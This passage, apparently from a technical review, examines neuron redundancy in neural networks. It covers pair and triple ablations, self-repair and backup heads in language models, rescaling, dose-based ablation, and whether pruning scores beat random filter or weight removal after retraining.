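| Network | Neurons in the layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Flowers | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT S-16 | 384 | 70% | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 80% | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 90% | 50% | 20% | 90% |
| VGG-16 | 4,096 | 95% | 80% | 80% | 95% |

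In ResNet-50, 90% of the neurons could be discarded for CIFAR-10 but only 20% for Flowers. Most of the neurons that were unnecessary for CIFAR-10 were therefore not copies of the rest, since copies would have been unnecessary for Flowers too. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so it may require little of the information in the layer. The figures measure how much of a layer is surplus for a particular task, whether because it is duplicated or because it is irrelevant to the task.

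This also explains why Nanda and colleagues found redundancy in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet while Doimo and colleagues found none. Nanda and colleagues trained new output weights for other, mostly easier tasks and accepted a 10% drop in performance. Doimo and colleagues kept the original weights and the original 1,000-class task.

The ability to work with random subsets of neurons declined as the layer became narrower. A ResNet-50 trained with only eight neurons in its last hidden layer needed about 90% of them. But dropout and a training penalty on correlation between neurons had almost no effect on this ability, which is another reason not to treat correlation as a measure of how many neurons a layer can lose.

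Nanda and colleagues also used centered kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two sets of neurons arrange the same examples. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist deliberately altered images, a random 10% of the layer's neurons scored above 0.9 when compared with the whole layer. However, subsets with similar scores could differ substantially in accuracy from one dataset to another. When accuracy fell, the loss was concentrated in a few classes, so neurons that look interchangeable on average may not be interchangeable for every class.

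### Removing pairs and triples

Joint removal tests whether two neurons duplicate each other's effect, while leaving all the weights unchanged. The experimenter removes the neurons separately, then together, and compares the damage from the joint removal with the summed damage from the two single removals. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* reports this test on a digit classifier with 20 neurons in its first hidden layer and 94.64% accuracy. Removing a pair often did more damage than the two single removals added together. For one pair, the network classified more than half of the images of the digit 6 correctly after either single removal but wrongly after both neurons were removed. The paper concludes that such neurons represent the same features redundantly, as A and A′ do.

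Removing two neurons together also had more than the sum of their separate effects in a case where removal improved accuracy. Removing neuron 5 raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 3.14 percentage points and removing neuron 10 raised it by 0.45, but removing both raised it by 5.16. The two may have pushed the same images toward the same wrong answer. Unrelated neurons could also produce such an excess. If the correct answer leads by 10 and each of two unrelated neurons contributes 6 to that lead, removing one leaves a lead of 4, but removing both makes the answer wrong. The experiment measured accuracy, so it can't distinguish this from duplication. The paper also gives only examples and doesn't report how many of the 190 pairs showed the excess.

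Pairs that matter only together may be rare in a large system. *Synthetic ablations in the C. elegans nervous system* (2019) predicts the effects of removing neurons from the roundworm. Among neurons with no predicted effect alone, 57 of 33,410 pairs had a predicted effect when removed together. Of about 2.8 million triples, 46 had an effect even though none of the pairs within them did. Testing only pairs would miss those triples, and it would also miss the collapse that Qin and colleagues caused by silencing four neurons in Llama-3.2-1B. A layer of 512 neurons has 130,816 pairs and more than 22 million triples, so testing every combination soon becomes impractical.

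*Perturbation Probing* (2026) measured the effect of removing pairs of the highest-ranked neurons together in two language models (184 pairs in Llama-3.2-3B and 43 in Qwen3-4B). For each of 16 prompts, it added up the differences between the pairs' joint and separate effects. These totals had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18 with the shortfall left by the single-neuron effects, and the study treats the interactions as noise around an additive ranking. The test could still have missed duplicates, because it only paired neurons from different layers, which excluded copies within a layer, and because positive and negative interactions can cancel in a total.

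### Ratios above and below one

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, also reports redundancy, but from the opposite result. He studied Geneformer, a model trained on gene activity in single cells. He removed features, not neurons. A feature here is a pattern of activity across a layer, found by an auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. For three features he computed

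$$R = \frac{|d_{ABC}|}{|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|},$$

where $d$ is the size of the effect on a feature in a later layer. The ratio was 0.74 for pairs, 0.59 for triples of features with related biological roles, and 0.56 for the one triple that mixed roles. Removing features together therefore did less than the separate effects would suggest, which he attributes to overlap between them.

Whether a ratio below one indicates redundancy depends on whether the experiment adds or removes components. The earlier toy neurons show the difference. A and A′ are copies, C and D are the exclusive-or pair, and A and B are independent.

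| Pair | Gain when added to an empty layer | Ratio | Loss when removed from the full layer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 30 and 30 alone, 30 together | 0.5 | 0 and 0 alone, 30 together | Above 1 |
| C and D | 0 and 0 alone, 50 together | Above 1 | 50 and 50 alone, 50 together | 0.5 |
| A and B | 30 and 10 alone, 40 together | 1 | 0 and 10 alone, 10 together | 1 |

Copies therefore give a ratio below one when neurons are added and above one when they are removed. Both studies removed components, so the digit classifier's result is what backup copies would produce. Kendiukhov takes the near-absence of ratios above one as evidence that the model has no logical gates requiring several features at once. But if a later feature needs all three inputs, removing any one of them switches it off and removing all three has no further effect, so the ratio is one third.

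Several other arrangements give ratios below one. Each triple contained one feature from layer 0, one from layer 5 and one from layer 11, so an earlier feature may feed a later one, and cutting a chain in two places does no more damage than cutting it in one. Effects in opposite directions can also cancel, even with exact copies. In the balanced-weights case, removing the copies separately changes the output by 51 and 49, but removing both changes it by only 2, for a ratio of 0.02. A low ratio can therefore occur with units that are redundant in the linear sense but cannot stand in for each other in the unmodified network.

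The effect size may account for part of the result. It is Cohen's $d$, an average change divided by a measure of spread. Suppose the spread is how much the changes vary from cell to cell, and $n$ features cause independent changes of equal average size and spread. Removing them together multiplies the average by $n$ but the spread only by $\sqrt{n}$, so the ratio of the combined effect to the sum of the separate effects is $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.71 for pairs and 0.58 for triples. These are close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, although the features in this calculation don't overlap at all. If the spread is instead that of the activity itself, which a single removal barely changes, the problem largely disappears. It is unclear from Kendiukhov's description of the method which he used. He also tested only eight triples, in one model.

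### Proving that a neuron can go

All these tests use a sample of inputs, and a neuron that seems dispensable on the sample might matter on other inputs. Lahav and Katz (2021), in *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification*, instead prove that removal is safe for every input in a given range. They tested the method on 45 small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, each with five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons.

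Some neurons can be removed because the weighted sum of their inputs never changes sign. If the sum is always negative, the neuron always outputs zero. If it is always positive, the neuron passes the sum on unchanged, so the next layer can compute the same quantity from the neuron's inputs once that layer's weights are adjusted. Other removable neurons change their output, but the change cancels out in a later layer or never alters the final decision.

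Lahav and Katz first calculated limits on each neuron's sum, then ran 100,000 random inputs to eliminate candidates that were clearly needed. For the remaining candidates, a solver searched for any input on which the original and reduced networks would disagree. If no such input exists, the neuron can go. For neurons whose sum only just changes sign, they also considered an approximation. If the sum lies between $l < 0$ and $h > 0$, the best straight-line replacement for the neuron has a maximum error of

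$$\frac{-l\,h}{2(h-l)},$$

which is about 0.05 for limits of −0.1 and 10.

Over the whole range of inputs, they could prove only 4.2% of neurons removable because the sum never changes sign. They then divided the range into 32,768 small regions and gave each its own copy of the network. In a sample of 50 regions, they could remove 82.5% of the neurons on average, and the solver ran out of time on another 7.2%. In some regions they could remove every neuron, leaving a purely linear formula, while in another they could remove only 58%. Few neurons in these networks are therefore needed in any one region, even though most are needed somewhere in the range. A test set confined to a small part of the range would make the networks look far more redundant than they are.

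These proofs don't establish duplication, since removing an idle neuron wouldn't alter the decision either. Proofs for single neurons also can't simply be combined, because removing either A or A′ alone would never alter the decision, but removing both might. Lahav and Katz therefore needed a separate proof for the whole set of neurons they proposed to remove, even though each had passed individually, and they obtained one in three quarters of the regions they examined.

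## Compensation in language models after a component is removed

Removing a component can have little effect on a network's performance because later components change their outputs in response. Researchers have studied this compensation mainly in language models. They have studied it more often in attention heads than in neurons because a head's contribution to the output is easy to calculate.

### Direct and total effects

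A transformer, the standard design for language models, keeps a running sum for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Attention heads move information from the sums of earlier words into the sum of the current one. Each neuron in the feed-forward (MLP) blocks takes the current sum as input and adds a fixed pattern of numbers to it, scaled by the neuron's activity. After the last layer, the model rescales the sum to a standard size and converts it into a score for each word in its vocabulary, called a logit. If we hold the rescaling factor fixed, the logit of the right word is the sum of one contribution from each component.

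A component's direct effect is its own contribution to that sum. The total effect of removing it is the change in the logit once all the later components have recomputed their outputs. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference between the two changes,

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the removed component's own direct effect.

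Suppose the right word has a logit of 7 in the intact model, and head P contributes 3 of that. If removing P lowers the logit only to 6, the change is −1 instead of −3, so the self-repair is −1 − (−3) = 2. At least three mechanisms could produce these numbers.

| Mechanism | Intact model | Without P |
|---|---|---|
| A backup, Q, contributes more | 3 (P) + 0 (Q) + 4 (rest) = 7 | 2 (Q) + 4 (rest) = 6 |
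| An opponent, N, weakens | 3 (P) − 2 (N) + 6 (rest) = 7 | 0 (N) + 6 (rest) = 6 |
| Rescaling amplifies the rest | 3 (P) + 4 (rest) = 7 | 4 × 1.5 = 6 |

Removing a second component distinguishes the backup, Q, from the opponent, N. Once P is gone, removing Q causes a further 2-point loss, but removing N has no effect because its contribution is already zero. Q can replace part of P's contribution, whereas N only cancels two thirds of it, so P's net contribution was 1 point while N was in place.

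Compensation without retraining can only come from later parts of the network, since neurons in the same layer don't receive each other's outputs. It therefore can't explain a flat curve for a classifier's last hidden layer, whose outputs go straight into the class scores.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" should end with "Mary". The model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, and the average lead was 3.56 logits. Three heads, which they called name movers, attend to the right name and copy it to the output. When Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of all three with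 averages from similar sentences containing three unrelated names, the average lead fell by only 5%.

After this removal, they looked for heads that directly affected the output and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". Four of these had already behaved much like name movers in the intact model. Of the other four, two copied both names equally and two copied mainly the repeated name. The small loss may therefore be due to both existing duplication and a change in what the backup heads do.

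Rushing and Nanda report that the backup heads began to copy names too when they received the running sum that the name movers normally read. This suggests that something the model adds to this sum between the two groups of heads normally suppresses copying by the backups.

GPT-2 Small also has two negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. They resemble N more than Q, so if they weaken after the name movers are removed, the lead can recover even if no other head copies the name.

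Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout during training had caused the backup behaviour, but *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found compensation in a model trained without dropout. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues removed whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer language model, on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a named player plays. To remove a layer, they replaced its outputs with those it had produced on other prompts.

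*The Hydra Effect* found that, for most prompts and layers, the total effect of removing a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several later MLP layers also lowered the logit of the model's preferred word less than they had before the removal.

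At the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, so removing a direct effect of 3 would lower the output by only 0.9. Increased attention contributions accounted for more of the compensation after early removals. After attention layer 23 was removed, almost all of the compensation came from MLP layers that lowered the preferred word's logit less than before. Most of the compensation at that depth therefore resembles the weakening of N rather than a backup replacing the lost contribution.

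### How rescaling and individual neurons contribute

Rushing and Nanda tested whether compensation also occurs when only one head is removed on ordinary text. They used samples of language model training data, with a million tokens (words or pieces of words) for most of the smaller models. They replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output on unrelated text. Most heads have a large direct effect on only a few tokens, so for each head they averaged self-repair over the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was highest.

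Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after a head was removed. Heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B also showed self-repair. No head or MLP layer comes after them, so the remaining explanation was the final rescaling.

If $S$ is the scale by which the intact model divides the running sum, and $S'$ the scale after a last-layer head is removed, the change in the logit is

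$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 1, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82, so a 2% change in scale offsets almost a fifth of the direct effect. Removing a useful head usually shrinks the scale because the head tends to write in the same direction as the rest of the running sum. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on about 91% of tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

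Rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to limit each token's percentage to between 0 and 100 to keep extreme values from dominating the average. They also describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the example with P, 30% of the direct effect would be 0.9 points, or 45% of the 2 points of self-repair.

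Another part of self-repair comes from MLP neurons that cancel part of a head's effect and stop doing so when the head is removed. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron subtracts $0.7x$ in response, removing the head can lower the logit by only $0.3x$. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often made large contributions of this kind. In Llama-7B, the neuron with the largest repair effect offset at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, although its layer has 11,008 neurons.

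They don't say how much of the repair these neurons account for overall, because small changes in the experimental setup could have changed the figure greatly. Adding up only the neurons that repair most would also exaggerate their role, since many others change slightly in ways that partly cancel out. The neurons involved also vary with the text. In one test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten for repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

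Rushing and Nanda conclude from this variation that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. They speculate that many components successively adjust the current prediction to improve it, so a later head can still do a task if an earlier one doesn't. They note, as evidence against this, that some basic types of head don't seem to be repaired.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of the apparent noise comes from the ablations themselves. They asked four language models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether short factual statements were true or false. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the fact asserted, and kept only the pairs the model judged correctly.

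They looked for neurons that carried the verdict, which they call the core. If a core neuron outputs $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing its output with $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}.$$

The dose is 1 in the intact model and −1 when the neuron takes its partner's value. At the midpoint, the dose is 0 and the neuron favours neither answer.

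Suppose a core neuron outputs 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation, which replaces the neuron's output with zero, gives a dose of −1.67 on the true statement, a stronger signal for the wrong answer than the false partner produces. But on the false statement it gives a dose of +1.67, which strengthens the signal for the right answer. Resampling gives a different dose for each value drawn.

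Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose and measured the contribution $E_r$ of each later component $r$. They did this by giving $r$ the output it would have on the partner statement under the corresponding dose, and recording how much the right answer's lead fell. Between −1 and 1, they fitted a straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda.$$

A component is a counterweight if its slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, meaning its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if the slope is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on.

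Of 81 later components (neurons and similar small units, called directions in the paper), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The lines were fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1, and they also predicted the contributions at ½ and −½ fairly well, with a median error of 9% of each component's response range. However, a component could pass the slope test even if its points did not follow the line closely. For two of the 68, a single line fitted to both true and false statements explained less than a tenth of the variation.

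One neuron in Mistral is a counterweight that can look like a backup because it opposes the right answer less as the dose falls. According to its fitted line, it lowers the right answer's lead by about 0.8 in the intact model and 0.4 at a dose of 0, and has almost no effect at −1. It does not replace the missing information at any dose in this range.

A counterweight in Gemma even supports the right answer at a dose of −1. But the core favours the wrong answer at that dose, so a neuron can help the right one just by pushing against the core, even if it has no other information about the statement. At a dose of 0, where a true substitute would be most useful, the counterweight's fitted contribution is still slightly negative.

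The core was a single neuron in Llama and two neurons in each of the other models. Ahmad and colleagues attribute 52.7% to 56.6% of the total effect on the verdict to the core, measured as the fall in the combined lead on true and false statements at a dose of −1. Swapping every component would reverse both answers and lower the combined lead by 200%, so the core accounts for a little over a quarter of a complete reversal, which is a large share for one or two neurons.

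### One mechanism or several

Ahmad and colleagues attribute self-repair to a single cause, a fixed response to the core that already operates in the intact model. When the core's signal weakens, a neuron that opposes it has less to oppose, so it needs no mechanism for detecting damage. The weights support this view. The more closely a component's incoming weights matched what the core writes, the steeper its slope tended to be (rank correlation 0.73). How closely they matched also predicted the component's contribution in the intact model about as well, so the relationship isn't specific to the response to ablation.

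They also tested the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small. Of the ten heads their intervention could reach, seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. This is a useful check outside the true-or-false task, but it leaves three heads unexplained.

The main experiments cover one narrow task, a true-or-false verdict read from a single position in the text. Ahmad and colleagues chose components whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth or falsity, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off instead of following the line. Zero and resample ablation can fall outside the tested range, so the law may not describe the experiments it is meant to explain.

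Ahmad and colleagues calculate that rescaling accounts for at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for three example neurons, one each in Llama, Gemma and Qwen. This doesn't contradict the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report, because a dose replaces one signal with another and needn't shrink the running sum, whereas deleting a component often does. Ahmad and colleagues state that their limit doesn't apply to deletion, so rescaling remains a separate source of repair when a component is deleted.

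In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) separated several sources of repair in one experiment. On the name-copying task, they zeroed ten heads that retrieve the right name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 Small. Later components and rescaling restored 0.97 points of the right name's lead. Heads that normally suppress the predicted name supplied 0.32 of these points by suppressing it less. The net change in all other heads and MLP layers supplied 0.51, which leaves about 0.14 for rescaling.

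The suppressing heads lowered the lead by 0.41 in the intact model, so even if they had stopped completely, they would have supplied less than half of the repair. But some of the 0.51 may come from other components that oppose the right name, and the components behind both figures might respond linearly to the missing signal. Ahmad and colleagues' results make a fixed, roughly linear response a good explanation for many individual components. They don't show that it explains all self-repair, and at least for deletion, rescaling must be counted separately.

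### Small damage and a large role

Gupta and colleagues also tested what happens when later heads can't compensate. In six sizes of the Pythia model, they removed comparable contributions from the name-retrieving heads, then repeated the removal while holding selected backup heads and the suppressing heads at their original outputs. The table shows results for three of the sizes, measured in points of the correct name's lead.

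| Model | Contribution removed | Loss in lead | Loss with responses blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, removing heads that contributed 0.80 points to the right name's lead slightly increased that lead. When the rest of the model was prevented from responding to the removal, the lead fell by almost the full 0.80 points. The heads therefore had a large role in the intact model, even though removing them did no measurable damage. The larger models lost more of the lead after a similar removal, so tolerance in a small model is a poor guide to tolerance in a large one. These results come from template sentences and a single task, and the decline in compensation with model size may not extend to other abilities.

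Compensation can therefore keep a top-first curve flat even when the score is accurate and the removed components have no duplicates. The retrieving heads of Pythia-410M would rank near the top by direct effect but near the bottom by the damage from removing them as a group. Rushing and Nanda argue that partial repair often leaves the most important components identifiable, because a few have far larger effects than the rest. But repair varies between components, so it can change the order of those with similar effects.

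The result also depends on whether opposing components are still present. In the example with P and N, pruning by signed direct effect removes N first, because its contribution is −2. The logit rises from 7 to 9, and removing P then lowers it by the full 3 points instead of 1. P's contribution and the rest of the model are the same in both cases. When N is still present, it weakens after P is removed, which offsets 2 points of the loss even though N could never perform P's function.

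## Retraining after important units are removed

Compensation happens while a network's weights stay fixed, but retraining changes the weights, so the remaining neurons can learn to do things they had never done. Accuracy after retraining therefore shows whether the remaining network can learn the task, not whether it already contained duplicates of the removed neurons.

Suppose the three-neuron layer contains an idle neuron, Z, in place of the copy A′. Removing A lowers accuracy from 90% to 60%, because nothing else supplies feature f. If the layer is then retrained on the original examples, Z may learn f and bring accuracy back to 90%. In the layer with A′, accuracy stays at 90% throughout. An experimenter who measures accuracy only after retraining gets the same figure for both layers.

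Measuring accuracy before retraining separates these two cases, but it can miss duplicates that need new outgoing weights to replace each other, as in the balanced-weights case. A compromise is to retrain only the layer's outgoing weights, which is close to what Nanda and colleagues did with random subsets of neurons. This tests whether the remaining neurons still carry the information, whereas retraining the whole network tests whether it can relearn that information.

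Recovery after full retraining is hard to interpret without these comparisons:

| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random removal of the same share of each layer | Did it matter which neurons went? |
| Equal further training for every version, including the intact network | Did extra training alone raise accuracy? |
| A network of the pruned size, trained from scratch | Did the surviving weights help, or is a small network enough? |

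The Mars classifier recovered with 95% of three layers switched off, but this may only mean that a small network can learn five classes. A failure to recover also needs to be compared with what happens when other parts of the network are removed. Chen and colleagues made this comparison and found that their ResNets recovered from losing any tenth of the weights except the largest tenth.

### Random filters against ranked filters

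Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018), in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, compared removing filters at random with using six importance scores to choose them, in a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet. They removed the same share of filters from each pruned layer, working backwards through the network and retraining for one epoch after each layer. They then retrained the pruned network for 12 epochs on a random tenth of the training images. In a separate comparison at 50% removal, they retrained on all the images. The table gives the final accuracy in per cent, compared with about 70% for the intact network.

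| Choice of filters | 25% removed | 50% removed | 75% removed | 50% removed, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ norm | 66.7 | 59.3 | 43.6 | 67.6 |
| Random | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.0 |
| Mean activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.6 |
| Share of zero outputs | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.1 |
| Entropy | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.4 |
| Entropy times mean activation | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.3 |
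| Gradient size | 63.6 | 54.3 | 37.9 | 66.6 |

After retraining on a tenth of the images, the norm beat random choice by about two points, and most of the other scores did worse than random. Retraining on all the images removed most of the differences between the scores. The norm's lead at 50% removal shrank to 0.6 points, and the gap between the best and worst methods fell from 5.0 points to 1.3. The table has one figure per method, so some of the remaining gap may be noise.

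In ResNet-50, removing filters at random gave higher accuracy than removing them by norm in all six comparisons, by 0.4 to 0.8 points. For example, when half the filters in 16 layers were removed, accuracy was 68.3% with random removal and 67.7% with removal by norm, compared with 74.5% for the intact network.

Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to plasticity, the network's ability to adapt, rather than to the quality of any score. They reason that if a score picked out only unimportant filters, removing them should cause little immediate damage and the network should recover quickly. But nearly all the methods reached their best accuracy after about two epochs. Random removal also did no more immediate damage than the other methods, except in the first four layers, where removal by norm did less harm. In the later layers, the scores therefore had little advantage even before retraining,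 so retraining isn't the only reason they looked no better than chance.

A score designed for a narrower task did no better than random choice. Mittal and colleagues pruned a network that only had to recognise 52 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, scoring filters with gradients computed from those classes alone. With half the filters removed, accuracy after retraining was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% when the filters were removed at random.

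*Revisiting Random Channel Pruning for Neural Network Compression* (2022) reports that newer scores perform only about as well as the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms when tested in the same setting, and that random pruning comes within 0.5% of more elaborate methods on ImageNet. However, its random pruning seems to involve searching among sampled networks, since the paper calls for a better sampling method to make the search more efficient. If so, its result is weaker evidence that the choice of filters doesn't matter than a good result from a single random draw would be.

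### What the pruned network keeps

Retraining seems to benefit from the weights that remain after pruning. In a longer version of their study, Mittal and colleagues also trained a half-width VGG-16 from scratch, and it reached 61.9%, about five points less than the pruned and retrained networks.

The pruned and half-width networks may differ in more than their starting weights. The half-width network has half the usual filters in all 13 convolutional layers, but the published filter counts for the pruned network cover only the first 11, so the pruned network may have been larger. It had also gone through the original network's full training before retraining, so the comparison is fair only if the half-width network trained for as long in total.

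They also varied which layers could change during retraining.

| Layers retrained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| All layers | 67% |
| Convolutional layers only | 66.2% |
| The pruned layer and its neighbours | 57.9% |
| Fully connected layers only | 8% |

Retraining only the fully connected layers didn't recover much of the accuracy, so most of the recovery came from changes in the convolutional filters. This suggests that the last convolutional layer no longer carried the same information in a different form. The result doesn't rule out duplicates within each layer, because a surviving copy may need new connections to the next convolutional layer, and those weights stayed fixed in this test.

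Retraining also changed the filters' norms, which one of the scores measures. Removal by norm left only filters with large norms in the eleventh layer, but retraining moved those norms back towards a bell-shaped distribution like the one left by random removal.

### Scores that choose layers rather than weights

Pruning before training is a stricter test of whether a score identifies particular weights. An untrained network has no learned function to duplicate, so the finished network gains all its abilities from training after the removal. Frankle and colleagues tested four scores for single weights in this setting. One was the weight's initial size. SNIP uses $|g\,w|$, the first-order estimate of the change in loss, where $w$ is the weight and $g$ is the gradient. GraSP uses $-w\,(Hg)$ and removes the weights with the highest values. Here $H$ is the Hessian and $(Hg)$ is the weight's entry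 in the product of the Hessian and the gradient. SynFlow uses no data and favours weights on strong paths from input to output.

Accuracy after training stayed the same or improved for all four methods when the positions of the removed weights were shuffled at random within each layer, with the number removed per layer unchanged. The scores were therefore useful for deciding how many weights to remove from each layer, not which ones.

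The initial-size score shows how this can happen. The usual initialization gives each layer's weights a spread that depends on how many connections its neurons have. Ranking all the weights by size therefore removes more from some layers than from others, even though the sizes within a layer are random. When Frankle and colleagues gave every layer the same spread, the method did no better than random removal.

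Shuffling SynFlow's removals improved accuracy in two ResNets when very few weights remained. Once SynFlow removes some of a neuron's outgoing weights, the incoming weights lie on fewer paths and their scores fall, so SynFlow tends to remove the rest and leave the neuron empty. At one high level of pruning, SynFlow left 52% of the neurons in VGG-16 empty, while shuffling the same number of removals left none empty.

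The random comparison therefore has to remove the same share of each layer as the importance scores do. In VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, pruning by SNIP or SynFlow scores could remove 59% of the weights without loss of accuracy, compared with 20% for random removal at about the same rate in every layer. Random removal does just as well as the scores when it matches their rates for each layer, so their advantage over the uniform baseline doesn't show that they identify important weights.

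Singh and Liu (2021), in *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*, offer a partial explanation. They measured how far shuffling moved the distribution of a layer's weights, using the Wasserstein distance (the least work needed to turn one distribution into another). The distance averaged 0.008 to 0.016 for shuffling and 0.041 to 0.065 for random removal across the whole network. But both procedures keep a random subset of each layer's initial weights, so the surviving weights alone should have much the same distribution. The gap probably comes from counting the removed weights as zeros. If so, it reflects the share of weights removed from each layer and adds little to the earlier finding.

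Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, found the same insensitivity to shuffling in SNIP, GraSP and "lottery tickets". To make a lottery ticket, researchers train a network, remove its smallest weights and reset the rest to their initial values. Su and colleagues also pruned networks using images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real CIFAR-10 data. This didn't reduce accuracy, so the methods had made little use of the data in choosing which weights to keep.

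Su and colleagues then used a simple rule to set in advance what share of weights to remove from each layer, and chose the weights at random. With 90% of its weights removed this way, a VGG-19 reached 93.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Lottery tickets and SNIP each reached 93.7%, the same as the full network, and GraSP reached 93.0%.

### Inverted scores and pruning after training

Inverting the scores, as described earlier, lowered accuracy for initial weight size, SNIP and SynFlow but not for GraSP. Frankle and colleagues also found that removing the weights with GraSP scores closest to zero improved accuracy, which suggests that the score's magnitude is more useful than its sign.

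Inverting a network-wide ranking also changes how many weights each layer loses, so the drop for the other three need not mean that they rank individual weights correctly, which would conflict with the shuffling result. Suppose one layer has 100 weights with high scores and another has 900 with low scores. Removing the 800 lowest-scored weights leaves 100 in each layer. Removing the 800 highest-scored weights empties the smaller layer and disconnects the network. Inversion can therefore do great harm even if the scores within each layer are meaningless. To test the ranking of individual weights, an experimenter would have to invert it separately within each layer.

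Shuffling does reduce accuracy when the method removes the smallest weights from a trained network, so the choice of individual weights matters there even though retraining follows. Frankle and colleagues also applied the scores partway through training, using current instead of initial weight size for the size-based score. With this score, SNIP and SynFlow, pruning later improved final accuracy and made shuffling more harmful. Random removal gave the same accuracy whenever they applied it, so the improvement wasn't simply due to pruning a better-trained network.

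The lottery ticket method also selects weights by their size after training, but Su and colleagues found that shuffling did not harm the tickets. The difference is that this method resets the weights to their initial values. A ranking of trained weights may therefore be informative only if the network keeps some of what it learned. This fits the one existing method that passed Su and colleagues' tests, which resets the surviving weights to their values from partway through training instead of the start.

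Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, present a method that passes such tests near the start of training. They argue that scores like SNIP and GraSP fail partly because they judge each weight separately. Their method keeps the weights fixed and gives each one a probability $\alpha_j$ of staying. It then adjusts all the probabilities together to solve

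$$\min_{\alpha}\; \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\alpha}\big[R(m)\big] \quad\text{with}\quad \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\alpha_j \approx \kappa,$$

where $m$ is a random selection of weights, $d$ is the number of weights and $\kappa$ is the share to keep. In the most successful version, $R$ measures how far the pruned network's outputs differ from the full network's. At the end, the method keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

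Shuffling or inverting the selection lowered accuracy. With 98.6% of a ResNet-20's weights removed, the method reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 62.6% to 70.2% for SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow. A lottery-ticket method that resets weights to an early stage of training reached 80.9%, but needed 3,058 epochs instead of 320.

Part of the advantage over SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow may come from timing, since Arora and Teuscher trained the network for 7.5 epochs before choosing weights. However, a version that chose weights before any training was also sensitive to shuffling and inversion. They also found that SNIP and GraSP often did worse on their own objectives than removing the smallest weights did when few weights remained. This supports the argument for choosing weights as a set, but it doesn't show whether duplication or another kind of dependence caused the problem.

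### Greater disturbance, better accuracy

Removing filters that matter can even leave a network slightly more accurate than removing filters that don't. Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019), in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning*, removed filters at intervals during training and measured the immediate damage as

$$\text{instability} = \frac{t_{\text{before}} - t_{\text{after}}}{t_{\text{before}}},$$

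where $t$ is test accuracy. A fall from 80% to 60% gives an instability of 0.25. Stability is 1 minus this number.

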